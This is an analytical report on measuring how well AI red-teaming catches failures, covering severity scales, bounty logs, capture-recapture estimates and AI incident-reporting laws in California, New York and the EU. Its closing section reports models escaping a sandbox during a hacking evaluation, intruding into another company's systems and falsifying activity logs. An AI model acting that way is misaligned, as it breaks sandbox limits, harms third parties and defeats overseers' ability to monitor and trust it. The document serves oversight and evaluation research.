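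An analyst can often settle the question by replaying the failure on the version the developer launched, though this may take several attempts because replies vary. If the same conversation produces the same kind of reply, a test of the model could in principle have found the problem. If the failure appears only with the product's prompt, tools and account settings, finding it required a test of the product. Outsiders usually can't replay a failure once the developer has withdrawn the version, as OpenAI did with the April update, so they depend on the developer to run the replay or keep the old version available to researchers.

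Deciding which later failures count as misses can change the apparent catch rate considerably. In the worked example, an outsider counted 12 published findings and 10 later failures, and got a catch rate of 55 per cent. If no test of the model could have caught five of those failures, the rate becomes 12 out of 17, or 71 per cent. If the same is true of eight, it becomes 86 per cent. An analyst can't use the child-related incidents to choose between these figures for a chatbot, because those incidents also involve recommendation feeds, toys and self-driving cars. Someone has to examine the later failures one by one, and should list those that testing the model couldn't have caught separately, since somebody other than the red team still needs to prevent them.

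## Can the severity of findings and incidents be compared?

The worked example treated all 100 failures as equally serious. Real failures range from a rude reply to working instructions for a weapon, so a developer that caught 45 of them may have caught the worst 45 or the mildest. Weighting each failure by its severity is hard because testers and the people who record incidents grade different things. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent grades what someone could do with the answer, while someone recording a chatbot's bad medical advice grades what happened to the patient who followed it.

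The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) grades incidents, which caused harm, separately from hazards, which could have caused harm but did not. The highest grade for an incident is "disaster", while the highest for a hazard is "serious hazard". Nearly everything red teamers find is a hazard, so even a finding that could have led to a disaster is graded no higher than "serious hazard".

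### The scales in use

Security researchers grade software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, as *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four are about how hard it is to exploit, such as whether the attacker needs special privileges, and one is about whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The other three are about the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data and systems affected. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score, and 9 or above is critical.

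The basic CVSS score leaves out how likely an attack is and how many people it would affect. The US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes scores for known flaws, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". FIRST, which maintains CVSS, gives a similar warning in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). In an example from *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, the insider threat gets the same severity whether a company runs a model on its own machines or on a supplier's, although using a supplier adds people who could abuse their access. CVSS is also a poor fit for psychological harm, because the basic score rates impact by loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a chatbot can encourage a suicide without affecting any of these.

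Bounty programmes sort reports into priority tiers. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without any action by that user, and as important, one tier lower, if the user has to click on something. Microsoft does not rate the severity of harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm, and decides only whether it is in scope for investigation. Google's rewards depend partly on the product. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one.

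OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty programme for safety problems in March. An attack that hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify, although an attacker could make up for a lower success rate by sending it to more people. General jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI runs private campaigns for some kinds of harm. Rules like these show how urgently a company wants to hear about a problem, which is related to how much harm the problem could cause but doesn't measure it.

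The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* is closer to a scale of harm done. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident on five levels for each of 13 kinds of harm. The research group MIT FutureTech gave definitions of the same five levels to experts forecasting harm from AI between 2025 and 2030. The table shows two of the tracker's categories.

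| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

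One death gets the same level as 90 deaths, and a loss of $50 billion has no level. The levels also aren't comparable across kinds of harm. Mylius (2025), who introduced the automated ratings in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, declines to claim that a given level is equally bad in every category. The tracker leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as lost jobs, and a "negligible" rating for one type of harm can mean that no harm of that type was reported. The ratings are rarely applied to events before release, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative classes only 2 per cent of incidents as pre-deployment.

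### A rare serious harm and a common small one

Users send a model 100 million messages. Before launch, testers found and fixed failure A, which would have occurred once in a million messages and done 10 units of harm each time. They missed failure B, which occurred 500 times and did 2 units of harm each time. Without the fix, A would have occurred about 100 times, for an expected harm of 1,000 units, equal to the harm B did. The table shows the share of total severity that the testers caught under each grading method.

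| Basis for grading | A (fixed) | B (missed) | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure counts the same | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Harm in a single worst case | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Harm already done | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

On the last basis, no developer could score above zero, because a failure fixed before launch does no harm afterwards. Combining the two records as they stand is no better. An analyst who took A's 10 from the testers' report and B's 1,000 from the incident record would conclude that testing had caught 1 per cent of the severity.

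Expected harm is the fairest basis of the four, but it depends on a failure rate that testers can only estimate. For a failure this rare, it would not be surprising if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. If A's true rate were one in 10 million, the share caught would fall to 9 per cent, and at one in 100,000 it would rise to 91 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that a harm of 10 is five times as bad as a harm of 2. CVSS scores can't be treated as ratios in this way, and Wunder and colleagues cite a criticism that nobody has justified the scoring formula empirically or theoretically. On the MIT scale, the dollar limits rise a hundredfold between most levels, so a "severe" loss, two levels above a "minor" one, may be 10,000 times as large.

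This greatly affects a weighted catch rate. Suppose 80 of the 100 failures in the worked example are minor, 18 are substantial and 2 are severe. The developer caught 45 of the 100, including 4 of the substantial ones.

| Weights for minor, substantial and severe | Catch rate if both severe failures were caught | Catch rate if neither was |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2, 3, 4 | 44% | 42% |
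| 1, 10, 100 | 61% | 18% |
| 1, 100, 10,000 | 93% | 2% |

Using the level numbers (2, 3 and 4) as weights achieves almost nothing, because the two worst failures barely affect the result. The hundredfold weights are closer to the dollar amounts, but they make the catch rate depend almost entirely on two cases. If a grader had put those two cases one level lower, the catch rate would have fallen from 93 per cent to 31 per cent.

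### How well graders agree

Graders often disagree by a level. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of ten incidents and independently rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement over these 100 ratings was 0.31 on a weighted kappa, which by convention is only "fair". Weighted kappa is read like the 0.67 in the study of incidents involving children, but it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Ten incidents is a small sample, and most incidents probably involve only a few kinds of harm, which would put many ratings at the bottom of the scale and can lower kappa even when raw agreement is high. Still, most of the harm the reviewers rated had already happened, and that should be easier to rate than harm that was only possible.

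Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, which is a low bar. In earlier spot checks of the tracker, Mylius estimated that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and found that differences were more common for harms that were not quantified.

Security has had much longer to settle on a severity scale, but its ratings are still inconsistent. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, then asked 59 of them to score the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, and 68 per cent of those 59 gave different severity ratings the second time. The properties of the questions explained errors better than the users' experience did, which suggests that hiring more experienced graders would not fix the problem. About 85 per cent of the users considered CVSS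 inconsistent, though 80 per cent still found it useful.

Errors in judging potential harm may tend to be overestimates, which would distort a comparison more than errors that cancelled out. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, had eight language models score 240 bounty reports for which the vendor and the researcher had already agreed a CVSS score. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for just under 50 per cent of reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39 per cent. Every combination overrated at least 45 per cent of the reports. The models often treated potential damage as damage the report had demonstrated, or assumed the worst case when information was missing.

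Most of these models are old, but a frontier model made a similar mistake in a case study. Given a report showing that a user's email address could be changed without a password, it inferred an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed and gave a score of 6.1. After the researchers restructured the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the same model gave 4.2. They tried this on only four reports, and the two published scores differed for three of them, so the correct score isn't always clear.

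Feng and colleagues offer a good explanation for the upward errors. A high score requires only one plausible route to serious harm, but a low score requires ruling out every worse route. Human red teamers face the same asymmetry, so their grades may also run high. Grades in the incident tracker may run low because harm that nobody reported can count as negligible. If so, a comparison would make testing look better than it was, because it would give too much weight to the problems testing caught and too little to those it missed.

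### Harm that nobody can establish

Incident records contain guesses about harm too. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from two of the public databases. When they couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case they could imagine. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered significant harm. This is a reasonable way to identify what can go wrong, but anyone who uses the data to measure actual harm will overcount it.

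Editors of the AI Incident Database constantly have to work with missing facts. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) distinguish facts that editors don't have from facts that nobody can obtain. The number of people harmed can be either, since a developer may know it and not disclose it, or may never have kept the logs. The database's core editing method does not deal with this uncertainty explicitly, but some of the classifications that researchers have added to it do. One of these classifies the technical causes of failures in 188 incidents. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage and the reasoning behind the label. The same labels would work well for severity.

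Another classification, applied to 214 incidents, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly. Paeth and colleagues report that it is inherently difficult to know whether intangible harm definitely occurred or only could have. Better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them.

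Severity also depends on what editors count as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or thousands. If 1,000 families each lose $5,000, each loss recorded separately is negligible under the MIT levels, but a single entry for the combined $5 million is substantial.

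When a developer fixes a finding before launch, there is no actual harm to measure. Anyone rating its severity has to judge whether an attacker would have found the jailbreak, received an accurate answer and acted on it without anyone intervening. Reviewers can disagree about each of these steps, and better records would not settle the disagreement.

Failures that a developer knowingly shipped offer a partial check on testers' severity grades, because testers can grade them before launch and then see how much harm they cause. If the failures graded worst do the most harm, the testers' grades for fixed failures deserve more trust. But developers presumably ship mostly the failures they consider mild, so the check would be weakest for the most severe findings, which count most in any catch rate weighted by severity.

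### What a shared scale would need

Much of the difficulty comes from combining several quantities into one grade. Graders could instead record potential harm, realised harm, likelihood, the number of people affected and reversibility in separate fields. Failure A would then have a potential harm of 10, a realised harm of zero and an estimated likelihood of one in a million messages. Failure B would have a potential harm of 2 per event, a realised harm of 1,000 in total and an observed rate of five in a million. A reader could reproduce any row of the earlier table from these entries. Reversibility needs its own field because a mistaken payment and a leaked photograph might do similar amounts of harm, but only the payment can be reversed.

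The fields for potential harm and likelihood should hold ranges. MIT FutureTech's experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each one was, and red teamers could do the same for a finding. "Unknown" also has to be a permitted answer. When a product's makers publish no details about a vulnerability, NVD assumes the worst and scores it 10. That is prudent when deciding what to patch, but in a comparison of AI developers it would make failures look more severe at companies that disclose less.

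The people who grade potential harm should not know whether testers or users found the failure. Someone who knows that a conversation ended in a death will find it hard to judge how dangerous the chatbot's replies looked beforehand. An editor could rewrite every case in the same form, describing the request, the system's behaviour and the conditions needed to trigger it, but leaving out dates, names and consequences. Different people would record the realised harm afterwards, because it would reveal who found the failure. Mylius did something similar in the MIT tracker, where severity ratings draw on a structured list of harms without the original reports' commentary, because the commentary had contributed to errors.

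Blinding would sometimes fail, because many graders would recognise GPT-4o's flattery from any description, and a language model used as a grader may have been trained on hundreds of articles about it. The organisers could test the blinding by asking graders to guess whether each failure was found before or after launch. If they guess much better than chance, their severity grades may reflect what they know about the outcome.

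## Can bounty logs reveal findings that were never published?

Bounty logs contain indirect evidence of findings that developers don't publish. When an outside researcher reports a failure and the developer replies that it already knew about it, somebody must have found it earlier. With the full log, an analyst could count these replies and estimate how many failures neither the developer's testers nor outside researchers have found.

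### What researchers can report

The main public bounties exclude much of what red teamers look for. Anthropic's May 2026 rules cover flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations, which researchers can report by email. Participants may not tell anyone else about a vulnerability without Anthropic's written permission. Anthropic has a separate programme for Fable 5 that accepts jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks.

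OpenAI's safety bounty also excludes general jailbreaks. It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security teams, so a complete count would need both teams' logs. Jailbreaks that unlock dangerous biological information go to a private programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, the agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

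*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Google's bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and sends content violations elsewhere. Nine of the 12 systems offer some route to public disclosure, but the survey found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A few reports do become public in other ways. For example, OpenAI offers to credit reporters by name in the security advisories it publishes.

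Developers have released some counts, but these mostly describe participation. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 chat interactions with Claude during a challenge in February 2025, and that four teams won a total of $55,000. These figures don't show how many different weaknesses the participants found, or how many Anthropic already knew about. Part of the reason may be that bounties are not designed for measurement. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) notes that they typically resolve problems one report at a time, without combining the reports to evaluate the system.

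A bounty log can also contain pre-release findings, because Anthropic has invited researchers to attack safeguards it had not yet released. An analyst would have to separate these findings from reports about released models.

### What a duplicate report proves

Anthropic pays only for the first report of a vulnerability that it can reproduce, so its staff have to compare each new report with earlier ones. They apply a rule for deciding which reports match, using records that outsiders never see.

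Reports are closed as duplicates for different reasons. Suppose a developer closes 100 reports as duplicates. In 80 cases another outsider had already reported the failure, in 12 the developer's staff had found it after launch, and in 8 they had found it before launch. Only those 8 are evidence of failures that the developer knowingly shipped. The researchers who sent them may learn only that someone had already found the failure.

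Anthropic's bounty rules could lead it to close a report as a duplicate even when the flaw is new. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before running some commands, and staff are working on a general fix for ways around this prompt. Anthropic still welcomes reports of such flaws, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix would deal with them. Anyone counting duplicates as earlier findings could therefore credit Anthropic with discoveries it hadn't made.

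Valid reports that are not duplicates are just as useful. If the failure was present at launch and the developer has no earlier record of it, it is a miss. The log could therefore separate the failures outsiders report into misses and failures the developer knowingly shipped. Neither a system card nor an incident database can do this.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture–recapture estimates how many items exist from the overlap between two independent searches. Ecologists use it to count fish by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has tags.

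Suppose internal testers find 120 failures in a model, outsiders find 50 in the same version, and 30 are on both lists. The outsiders found 30 of the testers' 120 failures, or a quarter. If they found a quarter of everything, their 50 failures are a quarter of the total, which must be 200. When the two groups find n₁ and n₂ failures and m are on both lists, the formula is:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

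Between them, the two groups found 140 different failures (120 + 50 − 30), so an estimated 60 remain that neither has seen.

An outsider doesn't have the testers' list. Suppose the developer publishes 20 of the 120 findings, and only one of them matches a failure that outsiders reported, because the developer had fixed most of the 20 before launch. For overlaps this small, statisticians often use Chapman's version of the formula, which is less prone to overestimate:

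estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 21 × 51 / 2 − 1, or about 535 failures instead of 200. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of matches.

| Matches between 20 published findings and 50 outside reports | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,070 |
| 1 | 535 |
| 2 | 356 |
| 5 | 178 |

If the developer had fixed nothing and published 20 findings at random, about five would have matched, since outsiders found a quarter of the testers' failures. The estimate would then have been 178, which is close to 200. So a short list adds fairly little error by itself, and most of the error comes from the fixes. But a short list also makes the estimate depend heavily on each match. Two analysts who disagree about whether one pair of failures matches could get estimates of 535 and 1,070.

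### Which way the errors go

Capture–recapture assumes that the set of failures stays the same between the two searches, that the groups search independently, that every failure is equally easy to find, and that the analyst correctly identifies which failures appear on both lists. None of these assumptions holds for AI testing, though an analyst with a good log could correct some of the resulting errors.

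Fixing failures before launch makes the estimate too high, even if the analyst has the complete internal list. Suppose again that a model has 200 failures and testers find 120, but the developer fixes 80 of these before launch. This leaves 120 failures, 40 of which the developer knows about. If outsiders find a quarter of each group, known and unknown, they report 30 failures, including 10 of the 40. The formula gives 120 × 30 / 10 = 360. An analyst who knows which failures the developer fixed can use only the 40 that remained, which gives 40 × 30 / 10 = 120 failures at launch. Adding the 80 fixed ones gives the correct total of 200. Updates that introduce new failures after launch also raise the estimate, because the testers could not have found them.

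Differences in scope usually have the same effect. Suppose the 200 failures are 100 jailbreaks and 100 agent failures, and testers find 90 of the jailbreaks and 30 of the agent failures. The bounty accepts only agent failures, and outsiders find 50 of them, including 15 that the testers had already found. Using all 120 internal findings gives an estimate of 400. Using only the 30 agent failures gives 100, which is correct for agents but leaves no estimate for jailbreaks. Both estimates also miss failures that neither group looks for, such as a harmful dependence that develops over months.

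When both groups use the same techniques, they find the same failures, so the search looks more thorough than it was and the estimate is too low. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI systems, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Developers' own testers can also try techniques that have already circulated. In the original example, ten extra matches from shared techniques would lower the estimate from 200 to 150.

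Payment rules probably have the opposite effect. A researcher who reads about a problem in a system card has little reason to report it, since duplicate reports earn nothing. This reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

Some failures are also easier to find than others, and both groups tend to find the easy ones. In the worked example with 100 failures, the developer shipped 15 that it knew about and 40 that testers had missed. If five of the 15 and ten of the 40 surface after launch, the formula gives 15 × 15 / 5 = 45 failures at launch, when there were 55. The estimate is too low because outsiders found a third of the known failures but only a quarter of the others. Even so, adding the 45 fixed failures gives a total of 90, so the testers appear to have found 60 of 90, or 67 per cent. The true figure is 60 per cent, and Jones's method from software engineering gave 86 per cent.

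Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate, since a broad rule creates extra matches and lowers it, while a narrow rule misses matches and raises it. If the analyst matches carefully and counts only failures that were present at launch and in scope for both groups, the remaining errors mostly lower the estimate, so it is best treated as a rough minimum for failures of that kind. A third list, such as the findings of outside firms the developer hired, would help show which groups' findings overlap more than expected by chance.

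Analysts can also make an estimate from duplicate reports by outsiders, without any internal findings. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses the number of failures reported exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂) to estimate the minimum number that nobody has reported, f₁² / (2f₂). If outsiders report 30 failures once and 10 twice, probably at least 45 more remain unreported. Copying again makes the estimate too low, because a jailbreak that spreads on social media can bring in many reports after a single discovery.

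### How often separate researchers find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured this overlap in ordinary software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that were not publicly known when the exploits were developed. It estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of such vulnerabilities within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in products including Chrome, Firefox and Android. It estimated that at least two parties independently discover 15 to 20 per cent of vulnerabilities within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9 per cent within 60 days and 20 per cent within 90.

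The studies don't necessarily contradict each other. RAND's vulnerabilities came from a private collection, and RAND counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so the data would exclude anyone who found the same vulnerability and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues used vulnerabilities already reported in products that many researchers were searching.

The estimate for AI depends heavily on which of these rates an analyst borrows. If outsiders report 50 failures in a model, assuming that they found 20 per cent of all its failures gives a total of 250, while assuming 5.7 per cent gives nearly 880.

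AI tools may also be changing how often different parties find the same software flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities that Claude had found in open-source software. In 18 cases, the software's maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, describes one case in which the security company AISLE had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic had revealed only some of its findings. Garrity expects such collisions to become more common as unreported findings age.

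### Making reports comparable

Even if every developer released its log, an analyst would struggle to combine them because reporting forms differ. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for the non-profit MITRE's form. Most ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box, but developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the location, and how the person reached the model. For instance, Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people also use it through other companies' products. Only Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public.

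The researchers designed FLARE-AI as a common form for reporting flaws, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the reporter fills in six required items and up to 30 in all, and can then download a machine-readable report or send it to several developers, security organisations and incident databases at once.

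Each report has an identifier. If recipients kept it, an analyst could recognise the same report in several logs without judging whether two descriptions match. This would prevent a serious error. An analyst who counted one report sent to five places as five independent discoveries would conclude that researchers had found nearly everything.

FLARE-AI can't supply a log itself, because it doesn't store reports centrally. Longpre and colleagues chose this design partly because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. They have tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

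Generative Red Team 2, an exercise at DEF CON in 2024, tried stricter rules. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received detailed model cards stating the model's purpose and what was in scope, reports had to be statistically valid, and an independent panel settled disputes. Because one alarming reply was not enough, such reports are easier to compare with the rates in system cards. A panel would be especially valuable for disputes about duplicates, since a developer avoids paying for a report if it rejects it as a duplicate.

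### What a useful log would contain

A log doesn't need to include any prompts to support these calculations. The table lists the fields that matter most.

| Field | What it allows an analyst to do |
|---|---|
| Identifier for the failure, and for any earlier report it repeats | Count distinct failures and trace duplicates |
| First finder: staff, hired tester or outsider | Separate internal findings from earlier outside reports |
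| Dates of first observation, report and fix | Decide whether the developer knew before launch |
| Model version, product, access route and safeguards | Check that both groups searched the same system |
| Type of failure, and the scope rules at the time | Compare only failures that both groups could report |
| Verdict and the reason for it | Separate duplicates from invalid or out-of-scope reports |
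| Success rate when staff repeated the attack | Compare the report with a test result |
| Severity, as the reporter and the developer each graded it | See where the two disagree |
| Number of participants, and their hours if known | Allow for how hard people searched |

The severity field should record each grader's rating separately. Garrity found that, among the findings in Anthropic's ledger graded by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

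That ledger is a good model for releasing sensitive records in stages, although it covers flaws in other people's software and not failures of Claude. Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries on 2 November. It had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew that maintainers had patched 629 of them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company writes a record of each finding and computes a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record and that cannot be used to recover its contents. At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and severity after it reports the flaw, and normally publishes the record when the disclosure period ends, so that anyone can recompute the hash to check that the record is unchanged.

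A developer could publish hashes of its red-team findings before a launch. If it later closed a bounty report as a duplicate, it could show the researcher the original record, and the researcher could use the hash to confirm that the finding was older than the report. This works only if the developer posts the hashes promptly. The commitment dates in Anthropic's ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared online, so an outsider has to trust those dates.

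### Why developers might refuse

As with system cards, security is a good reason to withhold techniques, but not dates, verdicts or broad categories. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks gives a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is public. Security also limits how far a developer could copy the software ledger. A patch eventually makes a software flaw safer to discuss, but Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks exploit a basic capability of the model and would take a long time to fix. Their full records might have to stay secret for years.

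OpenAI wrote in the rules of its first bounty, launched in 2023, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs", TechTarget reported. If that is right, counting them makes little sense. But OpenAI's later biology bounty for GPT-5.5 set specific criteria for success. A single prompt had to get answers to all five test questions, from a new chat, without triggering moderation. A developer can count successes defined this way, though it still has to decide whether two successful prompts exploit the same weakness.

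Raw totals could also make a developer look bad unfairly. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a surge in automated submissions, many of them invalid. A chart of submissions would have shown a sudden rise and then a collapse, even if the quality of the software had not changed. Rewards also affect how hard people look. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its top security reward to nearly $172,000 in November. Publishing verdicts and the dates when rules and rewards changed would prevent the worst misreadings.

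Developers would also have to correct their figures in public. This is awkward for a company, but an overlap estimate is worthless if nobody checks for duplicates. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its ledger totals, mainly because it discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. Garrity had earlier found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while the ledger listed 202 as fixed.

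Non-disclosure agreements are a weaker obstacle, since they exist largely for the developer's benefit and it could presumably release totals without naming anyone. A developer that still refused to publish its log could let an independent analyst match the findings and release only four numbers. In the example with fixes, these are the 80 failures the developer fixed before launch, the 40 it knowingly shipped, the 30 that outsiders reported, and the 10 that were both knowingly shipped and reported by outsiders. The developer's lawyers would probably object most to releasing the number of failures it knowingly shipped, but the calculation can't be done without that number.

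## What do developers have to disclose after launch, and who sees it?

No law requires developers to publish their bounty logs, but governments have begun to require the largest developers to report some of the failures they discover after launch, mostly to officials. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that only China and the EU had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California followed in September 2025, New York in December and Illinois in July 2026.

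### The duties in December 2026

| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and code of practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | "Serious incident" | Much the same as California's |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
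| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority |
| What reaches the public | Anonymised annual summary from January 2027 | No routine publication of incident reports | Annual reports from a new oversight office |

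California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury caused by someone gaining access to a model's weights or by the developer losing control of the model. A third covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

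The report can be very short. Under the law's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, the state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to cover the model's version, the number of users, or whether testers had seen the problem before launch. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

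Outsiders have had little evidence of how the law is working because the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The EU's definition is broader in some respects. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that it covers events that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The European Commission interprets the duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code allows two days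 to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers must also analyse the root cause, so a report to the AI Office could reveal what testing missed.

New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely but kept a shorter reporting deadline, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. From January 2027, Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours. In 2028, it will start requiring annual independent audits of whether developers followed the required procedures, though not of whether their models are safe.

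Under these laws, as in the AI Incident Database, a jailbreak that harms nobody probably doesn't count as an incident. If a chatbot encourages one user's suicide, the EU duty probably applies, but the American laws probably don't. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the EU code requires a report within five days, while California's law requires none.

California may soon widen its definition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Wolffe (2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*) reports that four lawmakers had drafted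 bills by 1 December, and that Newsom planned an order to let agencies prepare before the bills passed. SB 53's original duties still apply.

### The incident that California's law did not reach

Pressure to change the law came largely from an incident in summer 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company, Hugging Face, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

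OpenAI made the incident public and, according to LawAI, reported it to the EU's AI Office. But a California official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was physically injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

The law's exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that some of the models had falsified parts of their activity logs. This was arguably reportable deception, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI argues that developers can't make that judgement with confidence.

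SB 53 also might not have applied because it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI notes that public data do not establish whether the internal model mainly responsible was trained with that much computation.

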